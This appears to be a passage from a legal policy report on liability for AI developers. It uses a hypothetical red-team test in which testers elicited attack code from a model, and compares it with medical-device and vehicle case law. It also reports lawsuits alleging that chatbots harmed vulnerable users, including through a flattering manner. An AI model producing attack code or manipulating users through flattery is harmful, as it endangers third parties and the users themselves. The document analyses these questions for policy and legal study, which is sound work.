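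If the testers classified their findings, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep them out of court. Only the government can invoke the privilege, and it might do so against the developer's wishes. A developer that had done well in a classified test could then be unable to prove it. Findings that officials had never shared with the developer would also be poor evidence of what the developer knew.

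Lawyers sometimes try to protect a safety review from disclosure by commissioning it themselves. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A separate protection covers documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protection suits a routine test before release. After hackers stole data from Capital One in 2019, lawyers for the bank commissioned a report on the breach from an outside firm. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have obtained a similar one anyway. Most federal appeals courts also hold that a company gives up privilege in a document by voluntarily showing it to the government.

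Some companies have asked courts to recognise a privilege for honest self-criticism, with little success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply one to routine safety reviews. It said companies already have good reasons to carry out such reviews.

Legislatures have been more willing to protect environmental audits. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993, and more than 20 states followed with some form of protection. Typically, a company that audits its own compliance with environmental law can keep the audit report out of court, but it loses this privilege if it acts fraudulently or does not promptly correct the violations it finds. The privilege does not cover data that the law requires the company to collect. Some states also waive penalties for violations that a company reports and corrects. The Environmental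 Protection Agency has opposed the privilege, but since 1995 it has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations.

A similar law for AI would reward developers for repairing weaknesses as well as looking for them. But if a repair was inadequate, the patient might lose her best evidence, since she could not easily show the problem without reading the report.

Congress bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the Board publishes them. A similar rule for AI tests would let deployers and the public learn about a danger without putting the government's conclusions before a jury. A claimant's lawyers could still use the report to decide which documents and witnesses to request. For a legislature that wants both candid testing and effective lawsuits, this looks like a better model than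 audit privilege, at least for findings that would not help criminals.

### What the developer does with a bad result

In the hospital case, the developer's legal position depends mostly on what it did after learning that testers got attack code in 30 of 100 attempts.

The developer is safest if it added the filter and had the testers try again. The patient would then have to argue that 2 successes in 100 were still too many, or that the criminal used a method the developer should have anticipated. She could also bring a design claim, in which the quality of the testing matters less. If the developer added the filter but nobody checked whether it worked, her negligence claim would be stronger.

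In federal court, the patient generally could not use a repair made only after the attack to prove negligence or a defect, because judges do not want to discourage companies from making their products safer. California courts apply this rule to negligence claims but not to strict product liability claims. Many courts refuse to extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair, so it might not cover the root-cause reports that federal agencies asked developers to write in October 2026.

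Suppose instead that the developer released the model with a warning to deployers. This is better than giving no warning, but it is a poor defence if the filter was affordable. Under the Restatement, a warning does not normally excuse a company from adopting a safer design that it could reasonably have used. The warning is also hard to word, because a general notice that the model "may produce harmful output" would give the deployer almost no information, and criminals could use a precise one to get past the safeguards if it leaked. A warning is most useful where only the deployer can control the risk, for example by checking who its customers are.

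Releasing the model unchanged is the riskiest choice and the most likely to lead to punitive damages, but it can sometimes be defended. The developer might have concluded that freely available models already gave criminals the same help, or that the filter would have blocked too many legitimate security researchers. It might also have discounted the result because the testers used a version without safeguards. The developer would need records from the time to show that these were its actual reasons.

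If the developer had declined the test, there would be no report. The patient would need expensive expert testimony to reconstruct what a test would have found, and jurors might not believe it. Punitive damages would also be harder to win, because a company does not consciously disregard a danger it does not know about. An email in which a manager refused testing for fear of the result would make them easier to win.

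A developer that intends to fix whatever problems the testers find has good legal reasons to accept testing, but one that intends to release its model regardless may be better off not knowing about them. Current law therefore encourages testing least among the companies that most need it.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

The most important American ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the app's maker and Google. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed.

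Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the use of human mannerisms. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims, but Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Under this approach, the hospital patient should base her product claim on the missing filter. If she complained only about the content of the attack code, the developer could answer that the code was information, not a product.

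The ruling also shows how a safety review can count against a developer. Conway held that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care because they had foreseeably created a risk that they were in a position to control. Conway wrote that the complaint was "replete with allegations" that they knew of the dangers. It alleged that Google had cited its safety and fairness policies in refusing to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, and that Google employees had worried that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. Google's caution about the earlier chatbot thus supported the argument that the defendants had understood the risks of the later one.

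On failure to warn, the defendants objected that the mother had not shown that she usually read warnings or monitored her son's devices. Conway did not require this at that stage, and accepted as sufficient the mother's statement that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of its dangers.

*Garcia* is a limited precedent. Conway had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and so decided only that they would amount to valid claims if proved. According to the National Law Review, the defendants did not get permission for an early appeal. Character.AI has since settled (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

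Other developers still argue that product liability should not apply to chatbots. In May 2026, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", according to the summary in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

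A California court may give the first detailed ruling on whether a developer tested enough. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the California Superior Court ordered that lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine family's, proceed together. The claimants say that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequately testing how its flattering manner would affect vulnerable people. Other claimants make similar allegations about what OpenAI knew. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled the company's safety team to release GPT-4o sooner. These complaints concern OpenAI's internal testing, but a claimant could use a government report in the same way.

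On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general made similar allegations, suing OpenAI over what they called unfounded claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that Iowa brought a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, and that the suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa's count may produce the first ruling based on a developer's testing, though the court would be deciding whether the testing itself was dangerous.

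Developers have had some success in defamation cases. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that the judge found no negligence, citing OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. The judge did not think that releasing a product known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. That reasoning should help a developer that tests its model, finds a weakness and works on it. But defamation has its own rules, and a court may expect more care where people could be physically hurt. Some defamation claims also go forward, as in July 2026, when a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with his over Google's Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026).

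A recent California Supreme Court ruling about drugs may also limit what claimants can demand. The court held that drugmakers have no duty to bring an allegedly safer alternative to market sooner. Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* calls this a win for the industry, but not blanket immunity for early development decisions. If courts extended the ruling to AI, the patient could not win merely by showing that the developer had a safer model in its laboratory, but she could still argue that the model it sold was defective.

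### Can the patient sue the government testers?

If the testers had missed the weakness, the patient might want to sue the government, which has more money than most developers, but she would probably lose.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows people to sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, with several exceptions. The most important covers decisions that involve discretion. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), a fire that started in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 had killed more than 120 people. The claimants blamed federal aviation officials, who had certified that the aircraft met safety rules without checking every part of it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It held that relying on spot checks was a policy choice about how to use limited staff and money, and that Congress did not want judges to second-guess such choices through tort suits.

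The court set a limit four years later in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the regulations required. The court let the case proceed because an employee has no discretion to ignore a mandatory instruction.

CAISI's work looks much more like the spot checks in *Varig*. No statute prescribes which tests it must run on a model or how many attempts its staff must make, so the choice of tests is likely to fall within the exception. The patient would have a better chance if the government adopted a binding protocol and a tester skipped a step. Officials therefore have a small incentive to keep their procedures flexible, even though a fixed protocol would make results easier to compare.

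She would face other obstacles. The Act makes the government liable only where a private person would be under state law. In many states, someone who carelessly performs a safety inspection is liable to third parties, but generally only if the inspection increased the danger, took over a duty that someone else owed, or led people to rely on it. The patient had never heard of the test, so she could not have relied on it herself. She might argue that the developer did, but the Act also excludes claims based on misrepresentation, which could defeat a claim that the government wrongly reassured the company. Even if she won, she could not recover punitive damages.

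An English claimant would also struggle. In *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a public body does not generally have to protect people from harm by others unless it created the danger or took responsibility for preventing it. The AI Security Institute does not designate any system as safe, so a court would be unlikely to find that it had taken on that responsibility.

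Private testers have no such immunity. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval, allegedly without examining them properly. French courts have also held a German certifier liable over faulty breast implants. A private company that tests AI models will therefore want insurance, or a promise from the developer to cover its losses. A developer that makes this promise could end up paying for the tester's mistakes as well as its own.

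## Does government approval protect makers of medical devices from lawsuits?

Congress has protected the makers of some medical devices, but not AI developers, from most injury claims. The protection applies only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved that particular device as safe and effective. For most of the devices it reviews, the FDA decides only that the product is similar enough to one already on sale, and patients can still sue the maker.

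### Two routes to market

Until 1976, manufacturers could generally sell a new device in the United States without the FDA's permission. The best-known failure was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and some deaths. About 2.2 million American women used it in the early 1970s. In 1970, California passed a law requiring approval before sale, and Congress followed with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Under that law, the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and replacement heart valves in Class III.

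In principle, a new Class III device needs premarket approval. The manufacturer submits an application, usually several volumes long, that includes every known study of the device's safety, a full description of its components and manufacture, and the proposed label. The FDA weighs the device's likely benefits against its likely harm and approves it only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. As the Supreme Court noted in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the agency once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

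After approval, the manufacturer may not change the design, the manufacturing process or the label in any way that affects safety unless the FDA agrees. It must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

The lighter route, 510(k) clearance, is named after a section of the 1976 law. The manufacturer need only show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. Reviews took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, according to figures from a 1987 congressional hearing that the Supreme Court cited in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Most applications contain no clinical trial. Each cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next, so a new device may differ greatly from the original, which may never have been tested for safety. *Medical Device Dangers* (Horvath,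 2026) reports that the FDA had cleared 172,006 devices this way by July 2025 and had granted only 1,400 original premarket approvals.

### Clearance gives no protection

The 1976 law has a preemption clause that stops states from imposing requirements on a device's safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The clause does not mention lawsuits, so courts had to decide whether a jury's verdict counts as a state requirement, and whether the FDA's review creates a federal requirement that the verdict could conflict with.

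Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared that model of lead in 1982 as equivalent to older ones. Medtronic argued that the preemption clause barred her lawsuit.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It described clearance as "focused on equivalence, not safety". If the older leads were dangerous, the new one could be just as dangerous and still be equivalent. The Court also found that the FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form. In its clearance letter, the FDA had told Medtronic that clearance was not official approval and that suggesting otherwise would be misleading. The FDA's manufacturing and labelling rules did not help Medtronic either, because they applied to almost all devices and were not specific to this one.

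### Deceiving the FDA

The Supreme Court case *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned bone screws that surgeons had put in patients' spines. The FDA had twice refused to clear the device for spinal surgery. The manufacturer and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into plates and screws and sought clearance to use them in arm and leg bones, and the FDA agreed. Injured patients said the two companies had lied to the FDA about the intended use, and that the agency would otherwise have kept the screws off the market.

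The court held, without relying on the preemption clause, that federal law bars such "fraud-on-the-FDA" claims. The FDA can punish fraud itself, through civil penalties, seizures and prosecutions, and it has to balance safety against getting useful devices to patients quickly. The justices feared that state lawsuits would upset that balance. Companies might, for example, send the agency large amounts of information it did not want so that no jury could later accuse them of hiding anything.

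A developer that deceived CAISI could not count on the same protection. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, but CAISI lacks the FDA's powers to penalise a company or seize its product. Even without a fraud claim, the patient in the hospital case could sue over the missing safeguard and use the deception as evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

### Full approval bars most claims

In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to open a blocked artery. The label warned against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as his, and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture, but the FDA had granted the device premarket approval two years before the operation.

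The Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one. Premarket approval imposes requirements on the individual device, because the manufacturer must make it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. A jury that found the design or label inadequate would in effect be demanding something different. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the barred claims include strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, labelling and sale, to the extent that they go beyond the federal requirements.

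Justice Antonin Scalia argued for the majority that juries are badly placed to second-guess the FDA because they see the injured patient in court but not the patients who benefited from the device. His worry about sympathy is fair, but it understates what the law requires of jurors, who in many design cases must weigh a product's benefits against its risks.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients, had given no sign of wanting to end their lawsuits, and had not created any federal compensation to replace them. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel who wrote that even the most thorough regulation may miss potential problems. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with her about Congress's purpose but thought the wording of the clause settled the case. Members of Congress later introduced bills to reverse the ruling, but none became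 law.

### Parallel claims

Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, in which the duty under state law matches a federal requirement. If the approved design calls for a certain seal and the factory leaves it out, a patient injured by the resulting leak can sue for negligence, because state law then requires nothing beyond what the FDA required. But under *Buckman*, she cannot sue merely because the company broke a federal rule. Her claim must rest on a duty that state law imposes independently and that the FDA's requirements also contain.

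Federal appeals courts disagree about which lawsuits over approved devices can proceed. In 2010, the court that covers several midwestern states dismissed claims over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the court that covers the western states let a patient claim that the company had failed to tell the FDA about known dangers of a pain pump. Horvath concludes that some of these courts bar almost every suit over an approved device, while others let at least some failure-to-warn claims proceed.

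The Sprint Fidelis also illustrates a gap in the FDA's review. After approval, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve changes through a "supplement", and the legal protection extends to the changed device. By July 2025, the FDA had approved 53,165 supplements, about 38 for every original approval. Fewer than 1% were of the kind that routinely requires substantial clinical data. Laboratory tests are usually enough for a new feature or altered software. Horvath found that manufacturers had modified some devices up to 291 times.

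*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such change led to the recall of the Sprint Fidelis. By then, doctors around the world had implanted more than 268,000 potentially defective wires. The patients had lost most of their right to sue because of a thorough review, but the FDA had not reviewed the change as thoroughly.

### Recalls under each route

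Nearly all devices go through the FDA's 510(k) clearance instead of full review, so cleared devices would account for most recalls even if each one were safer than the average approved device. Recall counts are therefore weak evidence that full review produces safer devices, though early research seemed to show that it did. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* (2012), a systematic review, describes a study of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, of which 80 (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k).

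Dubin and colleagues corrected for this by tracking recalls through 2019 among 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017.

| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reaching the market | 310 | 28,246 |
| Devices recalled | 84 (27.1%) | 3,012 (10.7%) |
| Devices with a recall of the most serious kind | 16 (5.2%) | 216 (0.8%) |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 32.0% | 12.6% |

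Allowing for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the risk of any recall and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind. Approval probably did not cause the difference. Approved devices such as heart valves are inherently more dangerous than products such as wheelchairs, and manufacturers more often have to study approved devices after sale, so they find more faults. Dubin and colleagues also counted each approved device once, however many supplements it had, which gives a higher recall rate than counting every version would. Their figures show that full approval does not guarantee a device is safe, but cannot establish whether legal protection makes manufacturers careless.

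### What happened after *Riegel*

Better evidence on that point comes from *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), which followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, before and after *Riegel* changed the law. After the ruling, major litigation over approved devices fell relative to litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices, so *Riegel* protected manufacturers in practice.

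Their results also suggest that such protection may weaken companies' incentive to make safer devices. During major litigation over a category of device, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant company was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in that category. Applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended, and the companies' patenting never slowed. The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation had fewer reports of harm, and a smaller share of those reports involved death or injury. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so lower use could explain part of the fall in reports. Even so, the pattern fits the view that lawsuits push companies towards safer products but cause some delay.

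Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones. This could mean that useful treatments reached patients sooner, or that manufacturers took risks they would previously have avoided. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which Gentry and McMichael think is consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. Doctors are in roughly the position of AI deployers, since under the learned-intermediary rule they usually receive the manufacturer's warnings on the patient's behalf. Neither study directly measured whether the ruling led approved devices to injure more people.

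*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examined what happened when the FDA moved established types of device into a less regulated class. Moving them from Class III to Class II roughly tripled patent filings and applications to the FDA, compared with similar devices, without a significant rise in serious injuries and deaths. When the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, reports of harm fell.

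Rogers suggests that companies took more care because they had more to fear from lawsuits. When these changes took place in the 1990s, courts generally protected makers of Class II devices from liability but not makers of Class I devices. Safety improved most at large companies, which cannot easily escape a damages award by going bankrupt. Rogers found no notable improvement in safety from a later round of changes, made after Class II devices had lost their protection. This is some of the best evidence that liability can substitute for a light review. But it concerns familiar, fairly low-risk products, and an AI system that caused a large enough disaster could bankrupt even a big company.

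Lawsuits also depend on what the public can find out. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file some reports of harm and malfunction in quarterly summaries, which it did not publish. It received 5.8 million reports this way. Galasso and Luo found that published reports made major litigation more likely, while unpublished ones did not. A government that keeps AI test results secret may therefore give developers some protection without changing the law, because people are unlikely to sue over a weakness they never hear about.

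### Devices that contain AI

The FDA has already reviewed many AI products, most of which help radiologists read scans. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that 78% are for radiology. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains that nearly all AI-enabled devices came through 510(k), which does not require a trial on patients. Under *Lohr*, most makers of medical AI therefore remain open to product liability claims despite having been through a compulsory federal review.

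*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% for those without. The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a reported clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it did not, but the margins of error overlapped heavily.

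Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices involved how people used them, including failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected. Testing the software alone would be unlikely to reveal such a problem. A government that tests a frontier model before any deployer has built a product around it would be unlikely to find such problems either.

Manufacturers also update software far more often than they redesign a pacemaker. The maker of a cleared device must apply again before making a significant change, while the maker of an approved one files a supplement. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to accept a plan for future changes, such as retraining a model on new scans within set limits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application.

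Such plans suit AI better than approval of a fixed design does, but they could weaken a preemption defence. If a company retrained an approved device under its plan and the new version injured a patient, the patient could argue that the FDA had approved a way of changing the device, not the version that caused the injury. The company would answer that it had done exactly what the FDA allowed.

### Europe's private certifiers

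In the European Union, private companies do much of the work that the FDA does in the United States. The manufacturer of a high-risk device pays a "notified body", a firm authorised by a national government, to examine the device's design and the manufacturer's quality controls. With the firm's certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. The certificate does not protect the manufacturer from injury claims under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

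The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years PIP secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its application. By the time French regulators stopped sales in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. The company collapsed, and a court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison. With little prospect of compensation from PIP, many women sued TÜV Rheinland.

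TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not inspect the company's business records or the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had the implants removed, argued that it should have inspected both.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not meet the rules had to take all steps necessary to find out. The court left national law to decide when patients could claim damages from a certifier. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had received such evidence.

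French courts reached a different result after several reversals. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court revived the claims in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent. Part of the case against it was that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. EU rules adopted in 2017 now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

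The threat of such claims gives a private certifier a reason to check more carefully than the rules require. American law largely shields the FDA from such suits, so it has less reason to fear them. But an American patient in the same position could still have sued a manufacturer like PIP. *Buckman* would have stopped her from suing the company for deceiving the FDA, but she could have brought a parallel claim, because implants with the wrong gel would not have matched the approved design.

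PIP's fraud worked because the product TÜV Rheinland had certified was not the one that women received. An AI developer could create the same mismatch without fraud by updating its model after the test.

### What an AI developer would need for the same protection

Medtronic won *Riegel* because the FDA had judged one design safe enough to sell and then barred the company from changing it. CAISI does neither, so the developer can release the model and change it later. If a jury decided that the developer in the hospital case should have added a stronger filter, the verdict would not conflict with any federal requirement, because CAISI imposed none.

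For the same reason, developers would not get much protection if Congress copied the 1976 preemption clause and applied it to today's tests. The clause did not protect Medtronic in *Lohr*, even though the company had needed the FDA's permission to sell its product. Congress could instead write a broader clause that protected any developer that took a test. Developers would then get more protection for volunteering than most device makers get for passing a compulsory review.

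To reproduce the protection in *Riegel*, Congress would have to let an agency approve each frontier model together with its safeguards, and forbid the developer from changing either without permission. The June 2026 order expressly disclaims any such power. Under such a law, the hospital patient could sue if the developer had switched off an approved filter, but not if the approved filter had been too weak.

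To get this protection, developers would have to go through long reviews before every release and every significant update. They would probably press for something like the FDA's supplements, and with good reason, since a slow approval process could delay an urgent security fix. But if the agency reviewed updates only lightly and the protection still covered them, most models protected from lawsuits would soon be ones the agency had never fully examined.

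## What do vehicle safety rules show about certification and liability?

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, but people injured in those vehicles can usually still sue. A federal standard normally blocks a claim only if regulators deliberately left manufacturers a choice and the lawsuit would take that choice away. In Britain, by contrast, once the government authorises a car to drive itself, much of the responsibility passes from the person in the driving seat to the company behind the system and to an insurer.

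### Carmakers certify themselves

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 to reduce deaths and injuries on the road. Under the Act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. Nobody may sell a new vehicle that fails to meet an applicable standard or lacks the manufacturer's certification. NHTSA says in its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) that it does not approve vehicles before sale or certify them. The manufacturer attaches a certification label to each vehicle, and under *49 USC 30115* it may not certify a vehicle if it would have known, using reasonable care, that the certification was false.

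A manufacturer can therefore certify a car that no official has examined. According to an NHTSA notice, the agency's test procedures apply to its own compliance tests, and companies need not design vehicles so that the agency can run those tests. NHTSA checks compliance later and can fine a company up to $27,168 for each violation. Even a car that meets every standard may have a safety defect, which the manufacturer must report to owners and repair, usually for free.

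Tesla's Cybercab has strained this system. The two-seat taxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and it began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an audit of the technical data behind Tesla's certification of about 1,000 vehicles. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that the agency wants to know whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to driverless cars.

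Tesla could have asked for an exemption, but that would have limited how many vehicles it could build. Amazon's Zoox, which also makes a taxi without manual controls, has an exemption and may build only 2,500 a year. Zoox tried to certify its own vehicle in 2022. NHTSA investigated, and in 2025 Zoox accepted the exemption and agreed to remove or cover its certification labels. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's certification too, anyone injured because a Cybercab lacked a required safety feature will have a stronger claim.

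An accurate certification gives the manufacturer little protection in court. Under the Act's saving clause in the U.S. Code, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", which is law made by judges and includes most of tort law. Another clause stops states from setting a safety standard that differs from the federal one on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. A state legislature therefore could not require antilock brakes if a federal standard covered braking and did not require them. But the federal government has told the Supreme Court that an injured driver could still argue that a car without antilock brakes was defective.

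### When a choice blocks a lawsuit

In January 1992, Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, DC. She was wearing her seat belt but was badly hurt, and she sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. The federal standard required "passive restraints", which work without any action by the driver, in 10% of 1987 cars and a larger share in later years. Manufacturers could choose between airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices, so the standard did not require an airbag in Geier's car.

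In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the ban on differing state standards did not cover Geier's lawsuit, because the saving clause implies that some lawsuits will survive. Her claim still failed. The saving clause stops a manufacturer from using compliance as an automatic defence, but a state claim is barred if it would obstruct the purpose of a federal rule, a principle called conflict preemption.

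Five of the nine justices found a conflict. The Department of Transportation, of which NHTSA is part, had sought a mix of devices. It had once approved a system that kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled up, and drivers disliked it so much that Congress intervened. Officials feared a similar reaction to compulsory airbags, which were expensive and could injure children. They also wanted to compare the alternatives, and the U.S. Department of Justice's brief described widespread use of both airbags and automatic belts as "the only way to develop definitive data" on which worked better. If juries had made every company that chose belts pay for leaving out airbags, companies would have stopped choosing belts. The four dissenters thought the standard only set a minimum, so lawsuits over missing airbags would not obstruct it.

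Some lower courts then read *Geier* as protecting manufacturers whenever a federal standard offered options. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011). In 2002, another vehicle had hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Thanh Williamson, in a rear aisle seat, had only a lap belt and died. Delbert and Alexa Williamson were wearing lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. The federal standard let Mazda fit either kind of belt in the aisle seat, so the California courts dismissed the family's claim.

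All eight justices who took part ruled for the family. The choice of belts was not a significant objective of the regulation, because officials did not want a mix. They believed that shoulder belts were safer and that passengers would accept them, and left them optional in aisle seats mainly because they cost too much there. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had also written the *Geier* opinion, reasoned that most safety rules reflect some judgement about cost, and that if every such judgement barred lawsuits, every minimum standard would become a maximum. The government also told the court that it did not think its rule should block the claim.

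Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but called this method "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. He thought the saving clause settled the matter, and he saw nothing in the wording of the airbag and seat belt rules to justify opposite results. He had a point, because after *Williamson* a manufacturer that picks one of several permitted designs cannot tell from the regulation alone whether it is protected from lawsuits. Its protection may depend on why officials offered the choice and on what the government tells a court decades later.

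An AI regulator could create the same uncertainty. Suppose it required developers to use one of three safeguards against cyberattacks: a filter on requests for attack code, identity checks on users, or human review of suspicious activity. If the regulator offered the choice to find out which safeguard worked best, the hospital patient probably could not sue a developer for choosing identity checks over a filter. She could sue if the regulator had made the filter optional only because it was expensive. In either case, she could argue that the developer had carried out its identity checks badly, because that claim would not take away the developer's choice of safeguard.

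Developers currently have no such regulation to rely on. They might argue that the federal government has deliberately left AI companies free to experiment, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about boats in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat, and its propeller killed her. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it, but the court still let her husband sue the engine's manufacturer, because a federal decision not to require a safety device does not by itself stop states from requiring one.

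### Tesla and the distracted driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

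Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted speeding and looking away. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

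Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other groups filed briefs in July, after which the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Hand's ruling about the tugs without radios suggests that this objection is weak.

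Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such awards, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that a manufacturer that meets industry standards and works to reduce misuse has not shown the extreme disregard for life that Florida law requires. It relies on engineering standards that NHTSA has endorsed, and on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Bloom was not persuaded, and the jury had heard evidence about this crash that the *Banner* court had not considered.

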